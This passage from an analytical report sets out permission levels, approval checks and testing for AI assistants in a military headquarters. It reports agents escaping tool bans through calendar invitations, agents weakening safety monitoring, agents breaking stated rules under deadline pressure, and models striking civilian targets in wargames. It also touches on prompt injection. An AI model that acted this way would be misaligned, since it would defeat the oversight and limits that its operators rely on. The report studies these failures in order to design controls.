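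Some West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice even in a short experiment, so an officer might well approve some bad drafts at the start of a shift. The experiment can't show how much worse the checking gets by the end of a shift, because nobody in it approved messages for eight hours.

A headquarters could test whether its release officers miss more errors late in a shift by planting errors in the first and last hours, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for banks, and comparing how many the officers catch. If they catch eight in ten at 08:00 and four in ten at 15:00, shortening shifts at the release desk might help more than improving the assistant.

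It might also help to give the officer a third option besides approving and rejecting. Isode's proposed message format lets reviewers reply that they did not review a draft, which counts as no objection but not as approval. The final releaser would then know that a colleague had been too busy to read the draft, instead of seeing one more approval.

### Sharing out the officer's attention

The most promising remedy is to match the check to the type of message, as the Army did with precedence. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software would then block some outright, allow low-risk ones automatically and send the rest to a person. Suppose 60 of the 240 drafts would move a unit or change a time that others depend on. Checking each of those for five minutes would take 300 minutes, leaving 180 minutes for the other 180 drafts.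 That allows one minute each, or more if some are standard reports that need no individual release.

This depends on sorting the drafts correctly. Isode's software can let someone send messages directly if they are below a certain precedence or have certain subject codes. This makes sense for a human drafter, who answers to a superior for choosing the wrong code. But an assistant that chooses its own codes in effect chooses its own permissions. Without intending to deceive, it could file a change to the crossing time under "bridging status", and the message would be sent directly. Conventional software should therefore determine the message type from things the assistant can't reword, such as the addressees and the template. Precedence alone is also a poor guide, since a Routine message can send a convoy to the wrong bridge.

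Sampling suits messages that go out without individual release. Allied rules already call for regular checks of transmitted messages, daily or weekly depending on the workload. Suppose an assistant starts writing local times with the letter Z, which marks Greenwich time, in one in 20 standard messages. An officer who reads 20 of them a day has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake on the first day and about a 95 percent chance within three days. The officer would probably find the mistake soon enough to repair the template, but too late to help a unit that arrived hours late on the first morning.

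Two people could approve the text of a few messages, and Melnikov's procedure allows for several authorisers. If each misses one error in ten and they check independently, only one error in a hundred gets past both. But the second officer may see that the first has approved and look less closely. Isode's software shows reviewers where a draft stands in the sequence, which is convenient but could encourage this. It also has a separate mode that lets several reviewers comment to the drafter in parallel. Two independent five-minute checks on all 240 drafts would occupy five officers, so a brigade could do this only for messages such as a change of crossing site.

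Labels that identify machine authorship are easy to add, but it isn't obvious what recipients should do with them. A battalion can't ignore an order because software wrote it. If most messages carry the same label, readers will stop noticing it, and they learn little from "AI-generated" on a draft that three officers have rewritten. The 1990 Army regulation suggests a more useful approach. When recipients needed to know who had drafted a message, the drafter could add a name and telephone number at the end. A modern version might read "Drafted by assistant. Times and route checked by Captain Lee", followed by a number. The battalion would then know which details a person had checked and whom to call about them.

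Unlike labels, separate credentials also limit what the assistant can do. Under Melnikov's procedure, the mail servers reject a message that lacks a valid authorisation. An agent with its own account and no access to any releaser's signing key can draft a formal message but can't send it by itself, even if it writes that it has permission. This protection fails if the agent works on a computer where an officer has left the key unlocked, since a signature shows only that someone or something used the key.

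Shared accounts cause a similar difficulty. In Isode's software, several people can occupy one role, for example on different shifts. Some militaries also hide releasers' identities from recipients, and Melnikov allows for this with a group address. Both practices are reasonable, but if an agent joins the role or the group, outsiders can't tell it from the human members, so the headquarters needs an internal log of which person or program acted. These credentials also control only the channels that check them, so an agent that can't release a formal message may still be able to write "go south" in the chat.

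### When waiting is dangerous

Following these rules takes time, and people can die when a message is late. If naval headquarters had acted on the telephone call about USS Liberty instead of waiting for written instructions, the ship might have been far away by the time of the attack.

A releaser's check also adds relatively more delay than it used to. In 1990 the target for delivering a Routine message was six hours, so a five-minute check added little more than 1 percent. In a chat room that delivers messages in a second, the same check accounts for nearly all of the delay, so a staff under pressure would understandably want to drop it.

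The old procedures partly met this objection. The Department of the Army told releasers not to hold up a message over punctuation, grammar or matters of taste, and not to let messages pile up. Drafters carried urgent messages by hand from one approver to the next. Flash and Immediate messages were supposed to stay within 200 words, which also made them quicker to check. Commanders could authorise additional people in advance to release Flash messages, so a headquarters could have a releaser on every watch. This saved time while still requiring an authorised person to release each message.

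Some warnings shouldn't wait in a queue of drafts for a watch officer to review. One of the Army's examples of Flash traffic is a message diverting aircraft from a target that friendly troops have unexpectedly occupied. The staff could agree on a fixed warning beforehand and let an assistant that notices friendly troops on a target send it from its own account to the aircraft's controllers and the watch officer at the same time. A false alarm could still leave a company under attack without air support, so the message should give the evidence and let the controllers decide whether to divert the aircraft.

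At the river, the same approach would let the assistant tell the bridging company that the water is rising, using words the staff approved the day before. Telling the company to move to the southern site, however, is an order. If it is urgent, an officer can give it by radio in less than a minute, and the written message can follow.

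## Permission levels for assistants that can use tools

A brigade might let its assistant warn the bridging company about rising water but not order the company to move, although both messages go through the same function. Software outside the model has to enforce that limit, because a limit written in the prompt depends on how the model interprets it.

### From a proposed call to a logged result

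A separate program checks each of the assistant's tool calls, such as a request to send drone 2 to the ford until 05:00, before it runs. In the order Huang and Zhou describe, the program first looks for a rule that forbids the call. If there is none, it looks for a rule that allows the call without asking a person. If neither kind of rule covers the call, it goes to a person.

Suppose the brigade forbids all tasks for drones within ten kilometres of a border, and lets the assistant turn a drone's camera within the drone's assigned area. A call to turn the camera over the forest road runs at once. The same call for a drone that has drifted within ten kilometres of the border fits both rules, and it fails because the program checks prohibitions first. The flight to the ford fits neither rule, so it waits for the collection manager, as would any other request the rules don't cover.

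The program then logs the call, the rule it applied, the name of anyone who approved the call and the result. It also returns the result to the model, which may respond to a refusal by trying another function. An approval should cover only the exact call the officer saw, so if the assistant changes the drone or the time, the program has to request approval again.

An assistant's permissions can go out of date during a watch. Perhaps nobody depends on drone 2 at 18:00, but by 21:00 a battalion may have moved its scouts because the drone is watching a road. A program that checked permissions only at the start of the watch would let the assistant reassign the drone anyway. The cyber security agencies of five allied countries warn about such stale permissions in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and recommend checking every request when the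 agent makes it. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete a log need a human's approval.

Rules can be wrong, so Huang and Zhou add nested limits on the total damage, such as network restrictions and spending caps. A headquarters might cap the assistant at four drone hours and ten messages a night. The cap would limit the damage from a bad rule, but it would also stop the assistant on the busiest night, when the staff has the least time to take over.

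### Six levels for a headquarters

The brigade could assign one of six permission levels to each function the assistant can call:

| Level | Order | Sensor | Intelligence | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up the division's order | See where each drone is | Search reports about the ford | Read the message log |
| Draft privately | Write a fragmentary order for the officer who asked | Write a collection requirement for the manager to edit | Summarise engineers' reports for one officer | Draft a note to the bridging company |
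| Share a draft | Put a draft order in the battalion planners' folder | Show battalions a proposed drone schedule | Add a labelled inference to the shared map | Circulate a draft to other staff sections |
| Queue for approval | Prepare a change of crossing site for the commander | Propose taking the drone off the forest road | Propose a short version of the ford report for an ally | Present a finished message to the releaser |
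| Act within limits | Update the staff's own timeline after an officer changes a time | Turn a camera within its assigned area | Move a ford report up the engineers' reading list | Send the hourly river depth in wording an officer has fixed |
| Never | Sign an order | Send a drone across a hostile border | Lower a report's classification | Send free text from an officer's account |

When the assistant queues a call, it prepares everything and an officer carries it out with a click. At the "never" level, the assistant has no such function, so an officer has to do the whole job by hand. This is deliberately slower, because a busy officer can far too easily approve a border flight that the assistant has already prepared.

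A higher permission level can carry less risk than a lower one. An order in the approval queue affects nobody until an officer accepts it, while a draft in the planners' folder can prompt a battalion to move. A cautious brigade could therefore let its assistant queue orders but not share drafts of them.

The hourly river depth message also fits awkwardly in the "act within limits" level, which is meant for reversible tasks, because nobody can unsend it. It belongs there only because it goes out under an officer's standing authority.

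Permission levels need rules about who may change them. The five countries' agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a tool call needs human approval, and would bar agents from modifying their own privileges. In a brigade, the commander or an officer named in writing could raise the level of one function for one watch, after which it would drop back automatically. Technicians would enter only the changes those officers had chosen. The division could cap the levels a brigade may set.

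Lowering a permission level should take less authority than raising it. Any watch officer could do it at once, and the agencies recommend that software restrict an agent automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. But lowering a level can also be dangerous. If a watch officer withdraws the sensor permissions, the assistant stops replacing drones that run low on fuel, and the forest road may go unwatched. Whoever lowers the level therefore has to name a person to take over the assistant's unfinished tasks.

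### Why one overall autonomy level is too coarse

The best-known scale of this kind predates language models. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out ten levels of automation. At level one, the computer gives no help. At levels two to four, it offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. At higher levels it acts and tells the human afterwards, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the human.

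They also separated four functions that a machine can take over, and argued that each can have its own level:

| Function | What the river assistant does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Fetches new reports on crossing sites without being asked | High |
| Analysing information | Calculates crossing times and shows the assumptions | High |
| Choosing an action | Lists several sites and leaves the choice to the staff | Low |
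| Carrying it out | Sends the order only after an officer approves | Medium |

This assistant fetches reports unasked but can't choose a site. A watch officer couldn't tell what to supervise from a single label, whether "highly autonomous" or "barely autonomous."

Even four separate levels aren't enough to set permissions, because they describe only how people and software share a decision. A headquarters also has to know what happens if the decision is wrong. "Carries it out if the human approves" applies to both turning a camera and moving a brigade's crossing site, but a mistake would have very different consequences in each case.

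The older scale captures how far an assistant narrows the officer's options, which permission levels miss. An assistant that shows every possible crossing site needs the same access as one that shows only the site it ranks highest, since both just read and draft. The six levels also leave out the veto window. It could suit quick, minor changes, but an officer who was busy on the radio when the time ran out would appear to have agreed.

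A Brazilian proposal divides permissions by the kind of work instead. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe a coordinating agent that splits up a request and passes the parts to specialist agents, each with its own restricted tools. The agents would have the following permissions:

- For administrative work, agents could search and combine non-sensitive data quite freely, but only to produce reports.
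- Strategic work would give them consolidated intelligence, from which they could produce analyses and scenarios.
- In operational work they could correlate data across a theatre and propose courses of action, always subject to the operational commander's approval.
- For tactical work they could read a unit's sensors in real time, but only raise alerts and make suggestions.

A human would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it took effect. The design rules out autonomous offensive action.

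The proposal is useful because it ties access to a job and limits what each specialist agent can reach. But a brigade does administrative and tactical work on the same night, often with the same data. A logistics report is administrative, but if it wrongly lists twelve bridging trucks as serviceable, the staff may plan the crossing around it. The gate would hold a recommendation to cross for an officer to review, but the officer would see a plan that already assumed twelve serviceable trucks.

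Braga and colleagues haven't built the system. They suggest testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise and measuring, among other things, how often people override it and how long approvals take. They also cite research in which agents became less reliable as tasks grew longer. This is a good reason to limit how many steps an agent may take before someone checks its work.

### Whether anyone can undo it

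An assistant's permission to act alone usually depends on whether someone can reverse its mistakes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 17 November 2026) tries to make that judgment explicit by sorting 536 tools into five classes, each with a default permission. The tools are on 20 servers that use a common standard for connecting models to software. The headquarters examples below are not from the paper.

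| Class | Condition | Default permission | Headquarters example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside changes | Act alone | Look up the bridging company's position |
| Restorable | Someone saved the earlier state, the user can restore it, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft |
| Compensable | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand | Book a road slot that the staff can cancel |
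| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Open a restricted folder to another unit |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | Release drone video to an ally |

A draft order in a shared folder no longer meets the strict conditions for "restorable" once a battalion planner opens it. Some of the other classes need adapting. Waghmare and Sufi count physical changes as hard to recover, so a literal reading would require approval each time a drone turned its camera. Under their scheme, an organisation can lower an action's class if it documents the reason, unless the action discloses information. Sending the hourly river depth to the brigade's own battalions is a disclosure only if the brigade counts them as outsiders.

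The researchers then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks to see where different rules would have stopped the agent for approval. A simple read/write rule requires approval before any call that changes something. Their guard also requires approval before a call that could send information out, if the agent has already read data. Fetching a web page is one such call, because an agent can put a secret into the address it requests.

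An attacker misdirected the agent in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those attacks to a particular action. Their guard would have stopped all 29 actions for approval, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for 1,904 approvals, nine more than the read/write rule.

That is a good tradeoff if it holds up, but all 11 extra catches came from treating web visits as possible leaks. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same as the simpler rule. The runs were also recordings of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind current ones. Nobody approved or refused anything during the replay, and a tired officer might have approved some of the 29 the guard caught, so the replay can't show how much harm the guard would prevent.

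The class labels are also uncertain. AI tools helped draft them, and one of the two researchers then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. The tools being labeled were ordinary business and programming software, so a headquarters would have to classify its own tools.

The nine extra approvals come on top of the many that the simpler rule already required. Both rules required about 1.6 approvals per harmless run. If a brigade's assistant did 200 similar tasks in an eight-hour shift, its officers would receive about 315 requests. At two minutes each, answering them would take ten and a half hours, and approval fatigue would set in well before the end. The guard detects more attacks for almost the same effort, but a headquarters would still have to reduce the number of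 requests some other way.

The study's small recovery experiments may matter more to a staff than the replay. In one, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work, in all four versions of the test. A headquarters shares many documents that could be damaged this way. If the assistant puts a wrong crossing time in the synchronisation matrix at 18:00 and the fire support officer adds a smoke mission at 18:20, restoring the earlier version deletes the smoke mission. A safer undo program checks for later changes and, if it finds any, leaves the decision to a person. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

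### How far the effect reaches

Reversibility doesn't measure how many people a mistake affects. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the worst thing an agent did during an attack from 0 to 6. Level 0 is no harm, and level 1 is an attempt that a control blocked. Levels 2 and 3 are reversible and irreversible actions, respectively, that affect only the user. At level 4 the action affects another party or something shared, and at level 5 the agent gives someone new access. Level 6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions, such as sending a file to an outsider and then deleting the record.

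The study applied the scale to 410 runs in a simulated office with email, a calendar and shared files. One test removed dangerous tools from the agent's list as a defence. By the benchmark's count, this cut successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 40 percent to zero. But in one of the 55 defended runs, the agent, unable to send email, passed on the message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark did not count this as a successful attack because it checked only for an email.

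A headquarters could easily make the same mistake. If the brigade stops the assistant from sending messages but lets it write on the shared map, the assistant can still send "tanks use southern site" to every battalion as a map label. The brigade should give the same permission level to every function whose output the battalions can read.

Another defence marked outside text so that the model could tell it from instructions. The attack success rate fell from 48 to 40 percent, but runs at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three out of 50. Such small numbers could easily be due to chance. The other three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, took no harmful action in any run, although Owiredu-Ashley used only one well-known type of attack on them.

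The scale is designed to grade outcomes afterwards, but its questions can also be used as rules for permissions. A tool call that shares something or grants access could need approval even if someone can reverse it. If the assistant opens a restricted folder to the wrong unit, someone can close it in a second, but people may already have copied the files. The scale is less useful for comparing messages, because a lunch invitation and an order to cross at the wrong site both reach other people. The brigade still needs officers to judge the consequences.

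### How permitted calls still go wrong

Steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together, as they did when the simulated reconnaissance vehicles each collected a permitted part of a prohibited profile. This can also happen with a single assistant if it is allowed to read the draft order and look up forecasts on a public weather site. It reads that the brigade will cross at the southern site at 04:00, then requests the forecast for that place and time. Both steps are read-only, but the second sends the place and time of the crossing to the weather company's server.

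A rule that examines one call at a time would miss this. Waghmare and Sufi's guard would stop the weather request because the assistant had already read the order. The brigade could avoid repeated questions by approving a military weather service as a safe destination. Leaving this check to another language model would be risky. Owiredu-Ashley had three models judge the severity of recorded runs. They mostly agreed with the study's scoring program, but all of them missed all three escalating chains. They graded the worst single step and didn't notice that the next step made it worse.

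Permissions can also spread from one agent to another. Some agents start sub-agents for parts of a job, and if a sub-agent receives a copy of its parent's credentials, it can do everything the parent can. An assistant that queues messages and tasks drones might start a sub-agent just to read reports from an ally. If someone has planted an instruction in one of those reports, the reader now has drones to misuse. The sub-agent should have only the permissions that its parent holds and its own task requires:

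sub-agent's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

A sub-agent assigned to read reports doesn't need a drone, so it would not get access to one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that delegated permissions should expire and that the system should record who granted each permission and to whom.

Even a sub-agent with few permissions can ask a more powerful agent to act for it. Security engineers call the powerful agent a confused deputy. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses that agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. One remedy is to check the permissions of both whoever began the request and the last agent in the chain. If applied too strictly, this check would stop a battalion's assistant from asking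 the brigade's scheduler for a drone, because battalions can't task the brigade's drones. The scheduler should accept such a call as a request and put it in the collection manager's queue.

An agent can still read its instructions too broadly. "Keep the battalions informed about the crossing" could mean sending them the river depth or every change to an unfinished plan. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. In October 2026, as ABC News reported, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

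Stored rules should determine what an assistant can do, and an officer's instructions should never change those permissions. The assistant could still make mistakes within the rules. For example, it could use a general function for messaging battalions to send them an unfinished plan. Narrower functions reduce this risk. If a brigade replaces "send this text to these units" with "send this river depth", the assistant could still send the wrong depth, but it couldn't announce a new crossing site. However, the staff would have to build many such functions, and the assistant would be less useful whenever something unexpected happened.

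### Smaller staffs and wider permissions

Some military thinkers consider tight permissions dangerous too. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 CSIS study by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues that the American staff system still follows a Napoleonic model and is too slow for modern war. It calls for smaller staffs supported by AI agents and reports that they produce better options faster than large traditional staffs.

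Jensen argues in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* that headquarters have grown as armies added new kinds of information, and that drones and missiles can easily find large command posts. In Ukraine, Russian losses produced what people call the "Graveyard of Command Posts". If agents took over slides and routine estimates, fewer officers would have to work in the target area, and those who remained could spend more time asking what might go wrong. An approval rule that keeps ten people in a tent to click on requests puts their lives at risk, and its designers may not take that into account.

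Jensen's team compared three staff designs in scenarios of a Chinese blockade, missile strikes and an invasion of Taiwan. The Adaptive model, in which agents and people are in continuous exchange and the plan is never finished, performed best with each of the AI models they tried. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which makes the Donovan assistant used in the War College wargame, so independent trials would be valuable.

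The argument supports letting agents do more staff work better than it supports letting them act alone. The Adaptive model produces options for a commander to refine and carry out, and Jensen and Strohmeyer want people who can verify recommendations and take over if the networks fail. But a smaller staff has fewer people to approve the agents' work. The two and a half officers needed to check 240 drafts properly would be half of a five-person staff, which would have to widen the assistant's permissions or give it much less to do.

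Those who favour narrow permissions worry that permissions will widen gradually. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, warns that AI expands in small steps while its users doubt it less and rely on it more, until the limits of human control blur. A brigade might let its assistant send the river depth in March, road closures in April and route changes in May. Each step looks small compared with the last, so software could end up redirecting convoys without any officer having decided whether it should.

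The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend expanding autonomy in steps, but with continuous evaluation and readiness to reverse a step. A headquarters could make every wider permission expire after a month unless an officer renews it on a page that also lists the assistant's errors from that month. An officer would then have to decide again each month whether to permit route changes.

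An article in Military Strategy Magazine identifies two premises behind the idea of agentic staffs: that language models are suited to operational and strategic planning, and that relying on them is acceptable for the art of war as well as its science. Much useful delegation doesn't depend on either premise. A drone can turn its camera and a program can report the river depth even if language models are poor strategists. The case for wider permissions is therefore strongest for frequent, bounded tasks where delay does harm, and weakest for choices such as the crossing site, which a commander makes once and which commit a whole brigade.

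### What official rules require

Of the official documents, the five countries' guidance is the most detailed on agents' permissions. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released it on 1 May with partners including the National Security Agency. The guidance covers government and the defence sector, but it is advice and does not bind commanders. It recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" for now.

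The Pentagon has moved faster than that advice recommends. The Department of War (2026) included a project, Enterprise Agents, in its AI strategy of 9 January to produce a playbook for building and deploying agents. According to the department's *Launch of Agent Designer*, all three million of its personnel can now build agents without writing code and share them with their teams. One suggested use is turning images that contain controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret) into memos. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*, reports that Salesforce said in August that the department and the Army's Human Resources Command had approved the company's autonomous agents for missions with sensitive information.

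These uses may have good safeguards, and personnel paperwork is a sensible place to start. But the NSA, which belongs to the same department, has advised against giving agents sensitive work, while other parts of the department approve or encourage it. Shared agents also need a clear rule about access. If a shared agent runs with its builder's permissions, everyone on the team can use those permissions. So many people can build agents that no central office could review every one by hand.

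Individual services are working out their own limits. In the Army's cyber force, agents do specialised jobs under supervision, and commanders decide which operational risks the agents may handle, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that the command constantly refines human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents.

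The Pentagon has a firmer rule for software development. An instruction in force since 8 September treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Developers remain accountable for the code and must record the models and versions they used (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The instruction doesn't govern what a staff assistant may send or task, but it should apply to the program that checks the assistant's calls, because that program is security-critical. For example, if a developer used AI to rewrite the rule that keeps drones away from the border, a person would have to approve the new code.

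## Testing whether an assistant stays within its permissions

Even when a person has approved the code that keeps drones away from the border, an assistant can reach a forbidden result through steps that each pass the code's check, so testers must examine the whole sequence of searches, tool calls and messages. Suppose they tell the brigade's assistant to keep the bridging company informed, and it sends the company the correct river depth. The message looks fine on its own, but testers who read the full sequence might find that the assistant first tried to order the company to the southern site and sent the depth only after the software blocked the order.

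A sequence of steps can also be harmful when every step is permitted. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that arranges medical evacuations. The assistant requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and amends the cargo list, where a free-text note now mentions ammunition. Then it sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable on its own, but an aircraft that carries ammunition under a medical emblem misuses the emblem and loses its protection.

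### Knowing a rule and keeping it

The easiest way to test an assistant is to ask it single questions and mark each answer. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics to 21 mostly older models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for the top score of 95.4 percent.

GPT-4o did less well when it had to act. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In each, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. Every country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The conflicts were set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, but the region made little difference to how often models struck civilian targets.

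| Model | Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The civilian targets included hospitals and refugee camps. Dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, can be lawful to attack in some circumstances. Drinkall also used past conflicts to estimate the civilian deaths expected from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target. The average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which a test of single answers would have missed.

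We can learn little from these rates about a real headquarters. The models are now old, they played governments rather than staff assistants, and there were no human players for comparison. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. Still, GPT-4o's two results suggest that a high score on questions about the law is weak evidence that a model will make lawful choices later.

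*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor with newer models. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945 and measured how often their recommendations stayed within the legal limits that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 percent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, so these are not the newest models. The scenarios deliberately contain legal dilemmas, so an 8 percent failure rate doesn't mean that 8 percent of ordinary staff work would be unlawful. Three models graded the answers using checklists from military law experts, and all three were also among the nine tested.

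Small models that fit on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 percent on WARBENCH. When Li and colleagues compressed the weakest of them, Llama-3.2-3B, to save memory, its score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. A headquarters that compresses its model, for example to run it in a vehicle, has to test the compressed version because the original's results may not apply.

WARBENCH tests only recommendations, so it doesn't test whether an assistant stays within its permissions while it works. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It tested 12 open models on 97 office scenarios in which an agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule. The approvers were away, so the agent was supposed to leave the job unfinished and report. In some runs, the software instructed the agent to finish the task and made it continue up to six times when it stopped.

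That pressure raised the violation rate from 32.2 to 43.6 percent when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7 to 8.5 percent when the user stated it in the request. In 98.3 percent of the document-rule violations under pressure, the agent had already received the rule's text before it first used a work tool. One agent had to pay out a research grant that still lacked a signature. It noted that the emergency payment route was only for payments a bank had returned, then used that route anyway.

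Violation rates under pressure ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b, and Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. A watch officer is also usually easier to reach than the absent approvers in the scenarios. But military procedures are mostly in documents, and staff work often has deadlines. A headquarters should therefore test the assistant on tasks it can't finish within its permissions, such as getting an order to the battalions by 18:00 when the only officer who can sign it is away until 19:00.

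### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Tests can't cover every night the assistant will work, so testers have to justify predicting its behavior from what they saw. In Richard and colleagues' terms, a claim is what must be true for the assistant to be acceptable. The brigade's claim might be that the assistant never changes a crossing site without an officer's approval. Evidence is what testers observed, such as 300 exercises without an unapproved change. The argument is the reason those exercises are a good guide to the river operation, which might be that the assistant has the same model, tools, memory and kinds of reports in both.

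For their August 2026 review of testing for agents in command and control, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified seven properties that make agents hard to test: agents keep memories, adjust their priorities, connect to more systems over time, find new ways to act, choose their own sources, vary from run to run and delegate to other agents. These properties weaken eight assumptions behind the usual methods, which the review sorts into four groups. The river examples were added for this report.

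| Group | What testers usually assume | How it could fail at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two similar unit moves carry very different risks |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The assistant chooses which reports to open |
| Specifiability | The connected systems stay the same | An ally's system joins after the test |
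| Stability | Repeated runs are independent and come from a stable process | One early search changes every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory grows while the version number stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The assistant starts to favour speed over secrecy |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did separately | The fuel agent and the route agent assume different crossing sites |
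| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | One officer has 240 drafts to check |

Richard and colleagues conclude that an assistant can pass every required test without there being good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. The 300 exercises took place and the claim about crossing sites is clear, but the argument linking the two is weak because the assistant at the river may differ from the one in the exercises.

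They propose replacing broad claims, such as "the system is safe", with ten narrower ones:

1. The assistant is trustworthy for one stated role and setting.
2. Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
3. Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen.
4. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation.
5. They can trace that change to a cause and judge whether it was justified.
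6. Corrections reach every place where the assistant uses the old information, in time to matter.
7. Testers have re-established their confidence in the separate parts for the combined system.
8. They can observe and test what passes between agents.
9. They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread.
10. They can detect new abilities or goals that arise only in the combination.

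The seventh claim is harder to support than it may seem. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with less than 3 percent of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe results 43 percent of the time.

The third claim is probably the best place for a headquarters to start. Engineers can use ordinary methods to check whether the software lets a message out without a releaser's key, while it is hard to predict whether a model will try to send an order. They have to check every route out, including calendar invitations and map labels.

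The review used public sources, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and inferred most of the weaknesses by comparing the methods with the properties of agents. They also left out human supervision, so none of the ten claims covers the last row of the table. The review gives reasons to doubt that current tests can support broad promises like those made for Agent Network, but it can't settle whether human control of such agents works.

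### Two unit moves that look the same

Testers often divide possible cases into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour, then test one case from each. This is sensible for a program that calculates fuel, because if it handles 40 trucks correctly, it will probably handle 41. It works badly for the two reassignments in Richard and colleagues' example, where one moves a maintenance unit and the other moves the unit that screens the main attack. A tester who put both in one class and tested only the maintenance unit's reassignment would pass the whole class and never see the attacking force left unscreened.

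Testing more cases at random can still miss rare, dangerous ones. If one reassignment in 50 exposes another unit, a tester who checks 20 at random has a 67 percent chance of missing all the dangerous ones (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). It would be better to put units that others depend on in a separate class and test that class heavily. Testers could then ask for a reassignment just before an attack, or take a drone off a road after a battalion has moved its scouts.

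Someone first has to record those dependencies, and the commander has to decide which actions the assistant may take. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent can use whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander meant to grant it. Without written permission levels, the tester has nothing to compare the agent's actions with.

### What 300 clean runs rule out

Suppose the assistant completes 300 test runs without breaking a rule. If the chance of a violation in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is:

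(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest violation rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives approximately:

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean runs would occur less than 5 percent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

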